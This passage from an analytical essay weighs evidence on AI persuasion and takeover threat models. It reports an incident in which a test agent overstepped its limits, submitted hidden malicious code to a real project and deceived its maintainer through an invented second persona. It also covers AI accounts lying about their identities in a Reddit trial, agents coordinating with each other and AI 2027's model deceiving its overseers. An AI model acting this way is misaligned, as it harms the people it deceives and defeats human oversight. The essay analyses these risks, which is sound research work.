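At work, an AI may not have to wait long for a user to raise a subject it wants to influence. A laboratory technician who uses an AI assistant asks it about batches, suppliers and schedules every day, which would give it many chances to influence those decisions. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) studied this kind of influence on 50 specialists who analyzed data with an AI agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the favored option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

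Both options were reasonable, so the specialists had little reason to resist, and they might well have rejected bad advice. But some steps in a plan could look like a choice between two reasonable options, such as which of two suppliers to use.

### A secret trial on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on Reddit users who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and publicly credit any reply that changes their mind. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that AI-written comments did better than human ones, and that users didn't know AI was involved.

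The researchers reported that their accounts earned credit three to six times as often as human users. Linch puts GPT-4o's performance in the trial at the 98th percentile of real users. In OpenAI's own test, where contractors rated written arguments similar to those on the forum, the same model had scored at about the 78th percentile. Linch takes the difference as a sign that ordinary tests don't bring out everything a model can do.

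Lying may explain part of the difference. The AI accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor specializing in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Claims like these can win an argument because other users can't check them and may feel cruel for doubting them. The contractors in OpenAI's test were rating arguments and had no reason to be moved by a stranger's apparent suffering.

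The trial stopped after a public backlash, and Reddit let the forum's moderators release the AI comments. *How Far Did They Go?* analyzes those comments, including how the accounts presented their identities and signaled authority. The comments alone can't show which of these tactics worked, because the trial's researchers did not randomly vary whether an account told the truth about itself.

Beating 98% of forum users is very different from beating 98% of professional persuaders, because forum users range from dedicated debaters to people who type a single line. Crediting a reply takes one short comment, and some people may do it out of politeness. Nobody checked whether the people who credited a reply still held their new view a month later.

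The researchers deceived people without their consent. Linch condemns this but argues that it makes the trial more realistic, because an AI trying to take over would also act unethically. That seems right about the deception, but the audience was unusually favorable, since everyone who posted an opinion had asked strangers to argue against it. In that respect the trial resembles the open conversation in the eight-week experiment. The trial's high success rate is compatible with the tiny effect of covert argument on people who had not asked anyone to argue with them.

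### Looking for effects in elections

Tadepalli argues that if superhuman persuasion were available to every political campaign and intelligence agency, someone should have noticed it working. His first example is the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that. If the advertisements had changed many minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

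These results are weak evidence about the ability that experiments measure, because the experiments test conversations rather than advertisements. The Republicans might also have lost by more without the advertisements. Polls miss for many reasons, and they would already have included anyone the campaign won over before the last interviews. The results do count against the idea that AI has made political advertising overwhelmingly powerful, because if it had, $187 million should have bought a visible advantage.

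Text messaging is closer to the laboratory experiments, since a chatbot can hold a conversation. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, targeting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. If each long conversation were as effective as the open conversation in the eight-week experiment, the campaign would gain 36 to 71 supporters.

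An effect this size would rarely decide an election, but a few hundred attentive strangers could be very useful for a plan that needs five accomplices. Finding them would still require contacting 100,000 people, which the earlier calculation about recruiting showed is dangerous when even a small share of people report a suspicious message. The campaign didn't face this risk because texting voters is legal.

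Campaigns were experimenting with AI texts to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). The low response rate is therefore better evidence about whether the texts get voters' attention than about how they affect voters who are paying attention.

### Influence operations

Foreign governments have fewer scruples than most campaigns, but Tadepalli thinks their results are even worse. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report rated the five operations it described on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2 out of 6. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

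That report is more than two years old, and the models it covers wrote worse than current ones and couldn't run an operation by themselves. OpenAI can also report only the operations it catches. One that attracted a large audience while seeming completely human would be harder to catch, so the published cases may be less effective than average. But a fake account needs followers as well as good writing, and a state with thousands of fluent accounts still has to get real people to read their posts.

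Tadepalli also mentions an investigation in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. He doubts that any of them changed anyone's mind. He may be right, but nobody seems to have measured their effect. An operation can also be useful without persuading the public, for instance if a politician's staff mistake hundreds of fake accounts for widespread support.

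Some experiments suggest that AI could have more effect on politics than Tadepalli has found. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured political behavior, not just opinions, and found sizable effects. These results make it harder to argue that AI only changes what people say to a researcher. But the participants had agreed to the conversations, so the experiments don't show how a campaign would get voters to agree to them.

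People can find an AI trustworthy and convincing without changing their behavior, so high trust ratings are a poor substitute for measuring what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to an AI adviser, a human adviser or nobody. They found the AI more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human, and it gave them more facts, but donations were about the same in all three groups. In the contest with professional canvassers, the AI raised about three times as much extra money as the canvassers did. The results may differ because that AI was instructed to raise money, while Cheung's had the role of an adviser.

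### Getting people to listen

Simon expects AI's influence to remain limited for the foreseeable future because being persuasive is the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide the process in a similar way. A person first has to receive a message, and then has to accept it. The average effect on a population is roughly

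share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

In the texting example, at most 0.34% of voters had a long conversation. If the AI were twice as persuasive, the campaign would gain 142 supporters per 100,000 voters instead of 71. If one voter in ten had the conversation, the campaign would gain 2,100 with the same AI.

The same limit appears in the cost of persuasion. Simon reports an estimate of $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a saving of only about a quarter to a half, even though an AI can produce the words for almost nothing. Most of the remaining cost presumably comes from getting voters into the conversation.

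Trying harder to get attention can also annoy people. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment in the United States and Britain in which people found political outreach less acceptable, and more of a threat to their freedom, when its purpose was to persuade them. British participants were also less willing to take part. American participants were less willing too, but that difference could have been due to chance.

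Tadepalli adds that experiments make persuasion easy in other ways. Volunteers probably don't hold their views very strongly, and they tend to treat the AI as a trustworthy source. A political canvasser, by contrast, has to keep people from shutting the door. These are good reasons to expect a stranger's AI to have little influence. They apply less to an assistant that someone already uses and trusts, and that has their attention on any subject they raise.

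### How good AI is overall

Linch tries to account for both the experiments and the lack of visible effects. In October 2026, Linch's best guess was that AI was better at influencing people than the median person but worse than the median professional, such as an ordinary salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. Linch placed the best humans, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion, above both levels, and superhuman persuasion above the best humans.

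AI beat professional canvassers and champion debaters in experiments, and those results alone would support a higher estimate. Linch gives them less weight because the experiments are contrived and because, with some notable exceptions, AI persuasion in the world seems much rarer and weaker than one would expect from a professional. Linch is only moderately confident.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as persuasion. Linch's broad definition includes building relationships and capturing attention, and a salesperson has to find customers, get them to answer the phone and keep them for years. AI can be better than a professional at a 14-minute typed conversation and still be worse at the whole job. The whole job is the better comparison for recruiting accomplices, because an AI can't rely on a research firm to supply it with willing listeners.

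But a lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about ability than Linch suggests. The effects also depend on who has tried to use the models, how well they used them and whether AI companies stopped them. Early campaigns probably haven't made the best use of AI, just as the first campaigns to buy television advertisements probably didn't make the best use of television. An AI that planned its own approach to people might do better than a campaign that simply used a chatbot to contact its existing list of phone numbers.

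In a follow-up, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch still places AI influence within the human range but thinks it could soon exceed that of the best humans. Linch considers this among the most important AI abilities to worry about and expects it to be key to many of the earliest routes to takeover. So someone can accept most of Tadepalli's evidence about 2026 and still reject premise 3 as a prediction.

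### An agent that invented its own supporters

The clearest known case of an AI trying to manipulate strangers on its own initiative occurred during a test that went wrong. On July 28, 2026, security staff at AISI noticed unusual data leaving their research systems and found that agents under test had been acting against real people and organizations on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

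AISI had given the agents a cyber security challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the limits of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

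This agent mistook myNetwork, a real open-source network-scanning program, for a way into the simulated system, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). It proposed a change containing hidden malicious code, which would take effect only if the project's maintainer accepted the change.

Reuters (2026) later identified the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas. More than 20 employers had turned him down for internships that summer, so he was looking for projects to improve his résumé. He noticed the malicious code and posted a public warning.

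The agent insisted that the code was harmless. It then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to back up the first account and urge the maintainer to accept the change. It also edited the code to look innocent and claimed that the suspicious part was left over from private testing. Demir, who had warned about the code, told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude to help him assess it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change for security reasons.

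### How much the incident shows

AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking. The public doesn't get the models in this form. In some runs, AISI had also given the agents the wrong instructions, which led them to treat the challenge as unsolvable within its intended limits. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. AISI warns that a few events under such specific conditions can't show how likely this behavior is elsewhere.

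It is also unclear whether the agent believed it was acting in the real world. In its written reasoning, it seemed to recognize at some points that it was, and at others to treat everything as part of the test. An agent that thinks Lena Brandt is lying to a fictional maintainer is less alarming than one that knows the maintainer is real, but the malicious code would have been equally dangerous to myNetwork's users in either case.

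In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said the agents had largely done what people asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately give agents dangerous tools. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, takes the behavior itself more seriously. AI companies have a strong financial interest in preventing it, but similar behavior keeps appearing in models from different developers.

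Mitchell is right that the goal came from people, and nothing in the incident suggests that the agent wanted power. But AISI had asked it only to attack a simulated network, not to invent people or lie to anyone. In some runs, agents overstepped even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the impossible task doesn't fully explain their behavior. AISI said in its technical report, as relayed by Pinsent Masons, that it had never before seen unprompted deception this severe against a real person. The incident is a real example of the deception that some threat models assume an AI would use to reach its goal, but it isn't an example of the goal those models assume.

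The incident is weaker evidence about skill. The agent could write quickly and fluently, and it had invented a second person to agree with it, which no honest debater can do. It made Demir doubt himself but still failed. He could run the code and see what it did, so he didn't have to decide who sounded more convincing. People discussing housing policy have no test like that, which may be one reason AI persuades them so well.

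Claude helped Demir, even though Anthropic also made the model that tried to fool him. Claude had no part in the agent's task and simply answered a question about the code, whereas some takeover stories assume that AIs will side with one another against people. Another result fits that assumption better. One of AISI's agents left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

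### What one alert person changed

Demir had no responsibility for myNetwork and came across the code by chance. The maintainer might have noticed the problem without him. In principle, thousands of people can inspect a change to an open-source project, but far fewer do, and small projects may have nobody checking except a maintainer who works on them in the evenings.

AISI credits human caution with preventing the worst outcomes, but says that several cases were close calls that depended on someone's vigilance. No technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. Some people will always be less careful than Demir, and an agent that can approach many projects needs to find only one such person. But each approach leaves public evidence that can warn the next person, which is how the maintainer learned of Demir's doubts.

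Demir's warning stopped one attempt but not the agent. He thought he had caught a human hacker, and the agent considered coming back under a new identity. The calculation about recruiting accomplices assumed that a single report would end the plan, which was too optimistic in this case. The agent's activity ended only when AISI's security staff, who could see the traffic and switch off the machines, stepped in.

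## Which threat models depend on the assumption

Weak social ability would stop an AI in some threat models and barely affect it in others. The agent that invented Lena Brandt needed one maintainer to accept one change, while an AI that wanted to win over a country would need to gain and keep the support of millions of people. The table compares eight threat models on the same four questions, starting with the one that weak social ability would hinder most.

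| Threat model | Whose cooperation does it need? | How many people, and for how long? | Can money, force or automation replace them? | What if social ability stays weak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by mass persuasion | Voters or followers | Millions, for years | Force could, but only after the AI or its ally controls an army | It fails |
| Extinction plan with human helpers | People who do the physical work, and people who could stop it | A handful to thousands, for weeks or years | Money for some tasks, robots eventually for all | It mostly has to wait for robots |
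| Recruiting accomplices | People with access or a rare skill | One to a few dozen, for an hour or for months | Money often can | Simple errands remain possible, but insiders are hard to get |
| Misleading those who decide about AI | Executives, researchers and officials | A few dozen, until nobody can switch the AI off | Partly, if AI takes over the checking | It is harder, unless they already want to go ahead |
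| Takeover by a large AI population | Employers, server owners and suppliers | Very many, but through ordinary trade | Money at first, robots later | It is slower |
| AI-enabled coup | People who buy, approve and connect the systems | Fewer than an ordinary coup, for months or years | Automation replaces soldiers and officials | Little changes, because a human leader can do the persuading |
| Misuse | Someone who already wants to do harm | One person or a small group | AI can replace some accomplices | Little changes, unless the harm itself is manipulation |
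| Gradual disempowerment | Nearly everyone | Billions, for decades | Automation replacing people is how the harm happens | Little changes |

### Winning over a population

In a takeover by mass persuasion, an AI, or a leader acting for it, wins the support of so many people that they hand over power. TakeoverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that combines manipulation with long-term planning and presents this as one of many ways a takeover could happen.

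Money might not be the main obstacle. At the estimated $48 to $75 per voter persuaded by AI, a movement could win over 30 million voters for about $1.4 to $2.3 billion, which a large technology company could afford. But the price per voter would rise once the most easily persuaded people had joined, and many new supporters would stop supporting the movement, just as most of the AI's effect faded after the contest with champion debaters. The movement would have to persuade most of its supporters again every year, on a much harder question than housing policy.

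### Persuasion tools

Better persuasion could also do great harm without putting an AI in charge. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of the AI 2027 scenario, made this argument about what he called persuasion tools. He listed six kinds:

- analyzers, which test messages on different audiences, as campaigns and advertisers already do
- feeders, which choose what people read and watch
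- chatbots, which talk to people directly
- coaches, which study a conversation and tell a human persuader what to say next
- drugs that make people more suggestible
- the "Imperius curse", named after a spell in the Harry Potter books, which is an input that makes an AI obey an attacker

Kokotajlo thought these tools might improve faster than people's defences. A human persuader may meet only a few dozen retired engineers in a lifetime, but a company with millions of recorded conversations could find out which of a hundred approaches works best on that group. It could also learn from each day's results, whereas earlier propagandists had only slow and unreliable signs of success.

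Kokotajlo expected gradual progress, but thought that even small gains would matter. If a tool makes an idea spread 10% better each time people pass it on, then by the tenth round the idea reaches 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times as many new people as it would have without the tool. If a rival idea also spreads 10% better, neither gains on the other. But Kokotajlo expected access to be uneven, because large movements have more money and data for building tools. He predicted that fewer ideologies would remain, and that they would be stronger and more uniform.

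In this threat model, the catastrophe can come from another source, such as a war or a misaligned AI. A society divided between hostile ideologies would be worse at noticing the danger and agreeing on what to do about it. Kokotajlo argued that the important date is when it becomes too late to prevent an AI takeover, which could be well before the takeover. He gave a 5% chance that persuasion tools were a more important problem than AI alignment.

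The argument only requires persuasion tools to be somewhat better than what people use now, so evidence that AI can't convert whole populations doesn't necessarily refute it. A better test is whether AI has made public debate worse. In 2021 Kokotajlo predicted a great increase in AI propaganda from 2024, and separate online worlds for rival ideologies by 2026. He told Collier in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) that he had "basically missed" on this prediction.

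He remains very unsure how large the effect is. It might be as large as he predicted but hard to see, since the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, or it might be negligible. He also told Collier that a company trying to influence votes would do better with a very slightly biased chatbot than with an openly partisan one. The closest test of this is the eight-week experiment with a secretly biased chatbot, which had an effect equivalent to moving one person in a hundred. That is far too little for a takeover, but it could decide a close election if only one side had the chatbot.

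### Barnes's argument about trust

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, considered how a whole society might come to trust persuasive AI. In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), she described three systems. She guessed how likely each was to become possible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans, given about $100 million of dedicated effort:

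- **A highly competent persuader (15%).** People know that the AI may lie and show them fake videos. After talking to it for as long as they like, half of them still trust it above other sources for the next few days.
- **A companion (30%).** After some months, half of its users have an emotional bond with it. It affects their opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would.
- **An assistant (30%).** It is so reliable about things people can check that half of them trust it over their friends about things they can't. They let it filter the information they receive.

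Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". She included the condition about timing because an AI that could plan far better than people would be dangerous anyway, and persuasion would be only one of its tools. Persuasion would be a separate danger mainly if persuasive AI came early enough for people to spend years with it before an AI could plan that well.

She expected persuasion to be fairly easy to train because the results of a conversation come quickly. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations, and people could say after each one whether they had changed their minds. But she also thought evolution had probably made people hard for strangers to manipulate, and noted that past attempts at extreme manipulation, such as the CIA's MKUltra programme, had little success.

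Companies could build such systems without meaning to. If they train an assistant on customers' ratings, it may learn to tell people what they want to hear and strengthen their existing beliefs. Other groups might deliberately use persuasive AI to spread their views. Parents might then let their children talk only to approved AIs, fearing that a rival's AI would manipulate the children. The worst outcomes Barnes imagined were stable authoritarian rule, or groups so isolated from one another that they could no longer cooperate or correct their mistakes. She wanted people to adopt truthful assistants before persuasive AI became powerful, because whoever controlled it could later corrupt any attempt to certify AI as truthful.

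Barnes thought this danger was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger of alignment failure. Because the two overlap, she also suggested another way to count, in which about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure would involve society-wide persuasion and almost all would involve some deception.

Kokotajlo replied in the comments that Barnes had focused on exotic possibilities. He described a more ordinary world with no exciting new chatbots, in which AI makes censorship a hundred times cheaper and doubles the effect of propaganda. He thought such a world would still be very dangerous.

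No experiment up to 2026 shows an AI that meets Barnes's test for a highly competent persuader. Changing someone's view on a policy is much easier than becoming their most trusted source on everything. The assistant Barnes describes seems closer to what exists now, since many people in the British poll found AI's personal advice more helpful than advice from friends or family. But people can find an assistant's advice helpful without letting it decide what news they see.

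Weak persuasion skills in AI would not completely rule out Barnes's argument, because people would come to trust the assistant for being right about train times and tax forms, which takes no skill at persuasion. But the eight-week experiment suggests that changing their politics would take more than that trust.

### Extinction with human help

An AI's plan to cause human extinction depends strongly on social ability for as long as it needs human workers, since almost nobody wants everyone to die. A would-be dictator might help an AI take over in exchange for power, and a technician might help for $5,000, but neither can enjoy the reward if the plan kills them. The AI would therefore have to rely mostly on people who didn't know what they were helping with.

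The more people a plan needs, the harder it is for an AI to hide the plan's purpose from them. A few people might each do a small task that looks harmless, but the secret greenhouse-gas scheme in the RAND study would need whole factories. An AI could tell several thousand workers a cover story, but they would have years to compare it with what they were making. Outsiders would also notice the deliveries and the effect on the atmosphere.

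Weak social ability is therefore good protection against an early attempt at extinction, but only until robots can do the work.

### When a few people are enough

When a plan needs only a few accomplices, its chance of success depends mainly on its hardest step. Suppose a plan has nine errands that each succeed 95% of the time, and one step that requires an insider to break the law and succeeds 5% of the time. If the steps are independent, the plan has about a 3% chance of success. Making all nine errands certain would raise this only to 5%.

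An AI can pay people to run errands, so weak social ability mostly affects its chance of getting an insider's help. An engineer with access to something valuable probably has a good salary and a career to lose, and may have been trained to recognise suspicious approaches. The AI would have to find the rare engineer who was willing to help, or make the crucial step look like normal work. Both require social ability, but not debating skill.

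People who make decisions about AI could help a misaligned AI's plan without breaking any law, because they choose which models to release, what those models may access and whether to investigate a warning. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a survey of eight experts. On average, the experts thought a misaligned AI could raise the chance of a bad decision by about 20 to 30 percentage points, but they disagreed widely.

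These people may be hard to persuade, because they can test an AI instead of relying on what it says. But they increasingly use AI to run the tests and explain the results, so an AI could mislead them by reporting a false result. To do this, it would need some understanding of what they will believe, but it may need technical skill more than charm. It would also have to keep them from discovering the truth until they could no longer switch it off, and a single careful review could undo months of deceiving a company. An AI persuading a voter only has to keep the voter convinced until the vote is over.

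### When a person does the persuading

In misuse, a person who wants to do harm asks an AI for help. The AI doesn't have to persuade anyone, though the user may try to persuade the AI to help. The user can also do any physical work. The plan may fail because the model doesn't know enough, its safeguards work or the user is incompetent.

AI could make misuse more dangerous by reducing the number of people a plot needs. At the highest leak rate that Grimes estimated for conspiracies, a secret known to 200 people has about a 39% chance of getting out within ten years. If AI did the work of 180 of them, the chance would fall to about 5%. The AI would be replacing people who might have talked, so it would not have to persuade anyone. Misuse depends on social ability only when manipulation is the crime itself, as in romance fraud.

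The leader of an AI-enabled coup could also do his own persuading, using orders, promotions and personal loyalty to get people to install the machines that replace his soldiers and officials. An AI acting for itself would have no such authority at first, so it would have to wait for a military to adopt it for other reasons.

The huge population of AI workers in Karnofsky's scenario also has no human leader. If these AIs were bad at dealing with people, they might get fewer human allies and have more trouble hiding what they were doing, but they could still earn money and hack computers. Weak social ability would delay this kind of takeover more than prevent it.

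### Gradual disempowerment

A catastrophe might not need any human or AI to plan it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well, although nothing guarantees this. People steer these systems partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems' dependence on human work and thought also restrains them, even when nobody is trying to steer. For example, a ruler who mistreats his soldiers may lose his army.

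If AI did most of this work, both kinds of influence would weaken. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If companies needed AI instead, much of this money would stop going to workers. A company that kept people in charge of every decision might also lose business to a faster competitor that didn't.

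Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may become richer while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. As an invented example, suppose that the part of the economy serving people grows by 3% a year, while a part run by and for AI starts at 1% of the total and grows by 30% a year. After 20 years, the human part would be about 80% larger but less than half of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford basic needs such as land and energy because AI systems outbid them.

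States could change in a similar way. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices, which gives citizens some power even under a dictator. Governments that rely on oil revenue need their citizens less and can be less responsive to them. The same would be true of a government that relied on taxes from AI companies, and it could also have automated police that never refused an order. Citizens might still vote, but officials would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

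Manipulation comes into the argument mainly through culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers usually died with them. AI could write and spread ideas without human followers, and could test huge numbers of messages to find those that exploit people's weaknesses. This part of the argument would be weaker if AI stayed bad at persuasion, but the parts about work and taxes would be unaffected.

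Attempts to fix one problem could make another worse. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy what they needed, but they would become dependent on the government just as it stopped needing them. Companies that profit from AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion, for instance by hiring human lobbyists.

Gradual disempowerment needs more cooperation than any other threat model here, since nearly everyone has to go along with it. People would cooperate for their own reasons, such as a lower price or a better diagnosis. Each AI might do exactly what its owner asked, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that obedience in individual systems would not be enough to prevent the problem. Cooperation that people give for their own reasons is hard to reconcile with premise 2, the claim that an AI can get enough cooperation only through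 social ability.

### Handing over the keys

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a similar argument about a superintelligent AI that does have harmful goals of its own. It argues that such an AI would not have to seize power grids or financial systems, because people would already have put it in charge of them. The essay gives its author's view, not necessarily the institute's.

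According to the essay, safety researchers used to debate how tightly companies would confine an advanced AI. Even pessimists expected companies to keep it off the open internet. Instead, companies connected their models to the internet and let them run code, because this made the models more useful. Yudkowsky's AI-box game was about whether an AI could talk its way past a gatekeeper, but in practice there was often no gatekeeper.

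Competition could remove the remaining checks. In the essay's example, two investment firms have equally good trading AIs. One firm has a team study every recommendation before acting on it, while the other simply obeys. If the AI is better than human traders, the firm that obeys will make far more money because it can trade much more often. The essay predicts the same in other fields, and argues that the most capable AI would usually be the one people had connected to the most things.

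The essay's example assumes that the AI is reliable, which makes checking look like a waste of time. In August 2012 faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. A firm that checks its software may earn less in most years and still be in business after its competitors have failed. But this pressure to be careful comes from visible mistakes, so it would do little against a misaligned AI that traded well for years while it waited for a better opportunity.

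The essay argues that switching AI off is physically possible but would require agreement that people are unlikely to reach. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected to the cost and danger, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Switching off AI would require rival countries to agree, and opponents could point to the harm caused by outages such as the 2021 Texas power failures, which killed about 700 people.

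Pulling back from AI would also become harder with time. Suppose a hospital saves 100 patients a week, and then 200 after it adopts AI. Going back to the old methods would look like letting 100 people die every week, even though the hospital recently considered those methods acceptable. Because nobody can say exactly when AI becomes dangerous, some experts will always think one more improvement is safe.

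The essay weakens its own argument by observing that AI makes old software easier to replace and that organisations readily switch to better models. Organisations could therefore drop one suspicious AI without giving up AI altogether, if they had a trustworthy replacement. This would not help if every available model had the same problem, or if nobody had noticed anything suspicious.

On this account, the AI needs very little social ability. It gets its position by being useful, and people's disagreements with one another protect it afterwards.

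### Whether people would resist

People might refuse to hand over control even if AI never tried to persuade them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for describing a society that slides towards catastrophe with little resistance. Both accounts include plenty of feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. Jedlička thinks political movements, institutions and open conflict would change the course of events.

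People would also react to what they expected AI to do, not only to what it had done. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly cause upheaval before AI was capable of taking control. He calls this a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, a predicted point of sudden, drastic change in AI progress.

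This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth. But resistance might not succeed, and conflict could make things worse. For instance, a government that feared a rival's AI might give its own AI control of more weapons. Kulveit and colleagues also expect some people to resist, but think competition will eventually push them aside.

Resistance of this kind differs from the resistance in premise 3, where a technician has to refuse an odd request from an unfamiliar AI only once. To resist gradual disempowerment, managers would have to turn down useful software year after year while competitors bought it, and voters would have to support rules that made some things more expensive. Experiments on how well people resist persuasion can't show whether managers and voters would do this.

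### A takeover without superpersuasion

AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, includes several of these threat models, so it is a useful test of where a detailed takeover story relies on persuasion. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds signs in September 2027 that its latest model, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. A committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using the model.

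The scenario has two endings. In the one that leads to takeover, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue, mainly because a Chinese competitor is only two months behind and the evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. Agent-4 has hidden what it was doing, but it doesn't have to persuade anyone, because human executives argue for continuing.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. Agent-5 makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence and nothing alarming. It becomes a trusted adviser to senior officials, gives them excellent but slightly biased advice, and trades political favours. It also convinces the US military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI tells its own government the same about the United States. Both countries then give AI more control over their armed forces.

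The AI pays for physical labour. People who have lost their jobs move to special economic zones for very high salaries and build factories, following instructions that Agent-5 sends to their phones and glasses. By the end of 2028 the factories are making a million robots a month. In 2030, once robots have removed the need for human helpers, the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons.

AI 2027 expresses uncertainty about whether even a superintelligent AI could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so the scenario leaves this out. According to AI 2027, the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as an ordinary corporate lobbyist. The published summary does say that the AI's superhuman persuasion helps the rollout go smoothly, but it adds that using the AI widely is "what the humans wanted to do anyways".

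The claim about an ordinary lobbyist seems right for most of the plot, because officials want to beat China, workers want high wages and nearly everybody finds the AI useful. But an ordinary lobbyist couldn't hide his aims from a team of researchers who could examine his brain. Agent-4 and Agent-5 have to deceive such a team for months, so the story depends heavily on deception, though little on persuasion. Until the end of 2027 it is mostly about misleading a few decision-makers, and after that it looks more like *Takeover Not Required*.

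People have the most influence when the committee votes. If two members had changed sides, the company would have gone back to a weaker model. In the ending where it does, researchers switch to a design that lets them follow an AI's reasoning, and they catch the misalignment. That ending is also dangerous, because the resulting superintelligence obeys a small committee that could use it to take complete power, with little need to persuade the public.

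AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 AI was advancing at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. A slower pace would give a real committee more time to investigate, but it would not make the AI rely more on persuasion.

### What weak persuasion would rule out

If AI turned out to be permanently bad at influencing people, there would be little reason to fear a takeover by mass persuasion, and an AI whose extinction plan needed many helpers would have to wait until robots could do their work. Much of the danger would remain, however. If Barnes is right that about a quarter of catastrophes resembling alignment failure involve persuasion across a whole society, ruling out such persuasion would prevent at most about a quarter of them, and fewer if the AI could reach the same goal in another way.

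Assessing plans that need a few accomplices or misled decision-makers requires different evidence. An AI could score badly in debates with thousands of volunteers and still deceive one research team by giving it false results. Ruling these plans out would require showing that AI can't deceive well-informed people who have time to check, or that someone would reliably catch it. An AI's success at changing strangers' views on housing policy is little evidence for either.

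Weak persuasion would be even less reassuring about misuse, AI-enabled coups, a large AI population or gradual disempowerment. Strong persuasion could make all of them easier, for example by helping companies defeat regulations, but none of them requires it. How soon they become possible depends more on how quickly machines can replace people and how much control people are willing to give up for something useful.

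## How companies and governments treat manipulation in their risk rules

The leading AI companies publish frameworks that name the abilities they consider most dangerous, set thresholds for them, and list the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. A company has a reason to set a threshold for manipulation if it expects AI to cause a catastrophe by influencing people, but it can leave manipulation to its ordinary rules for users if it expects people to resist or to repair the damage in time. In 2025 OpenAI and Google made opposite choices on this within about five months of each other.

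### Google's threshold

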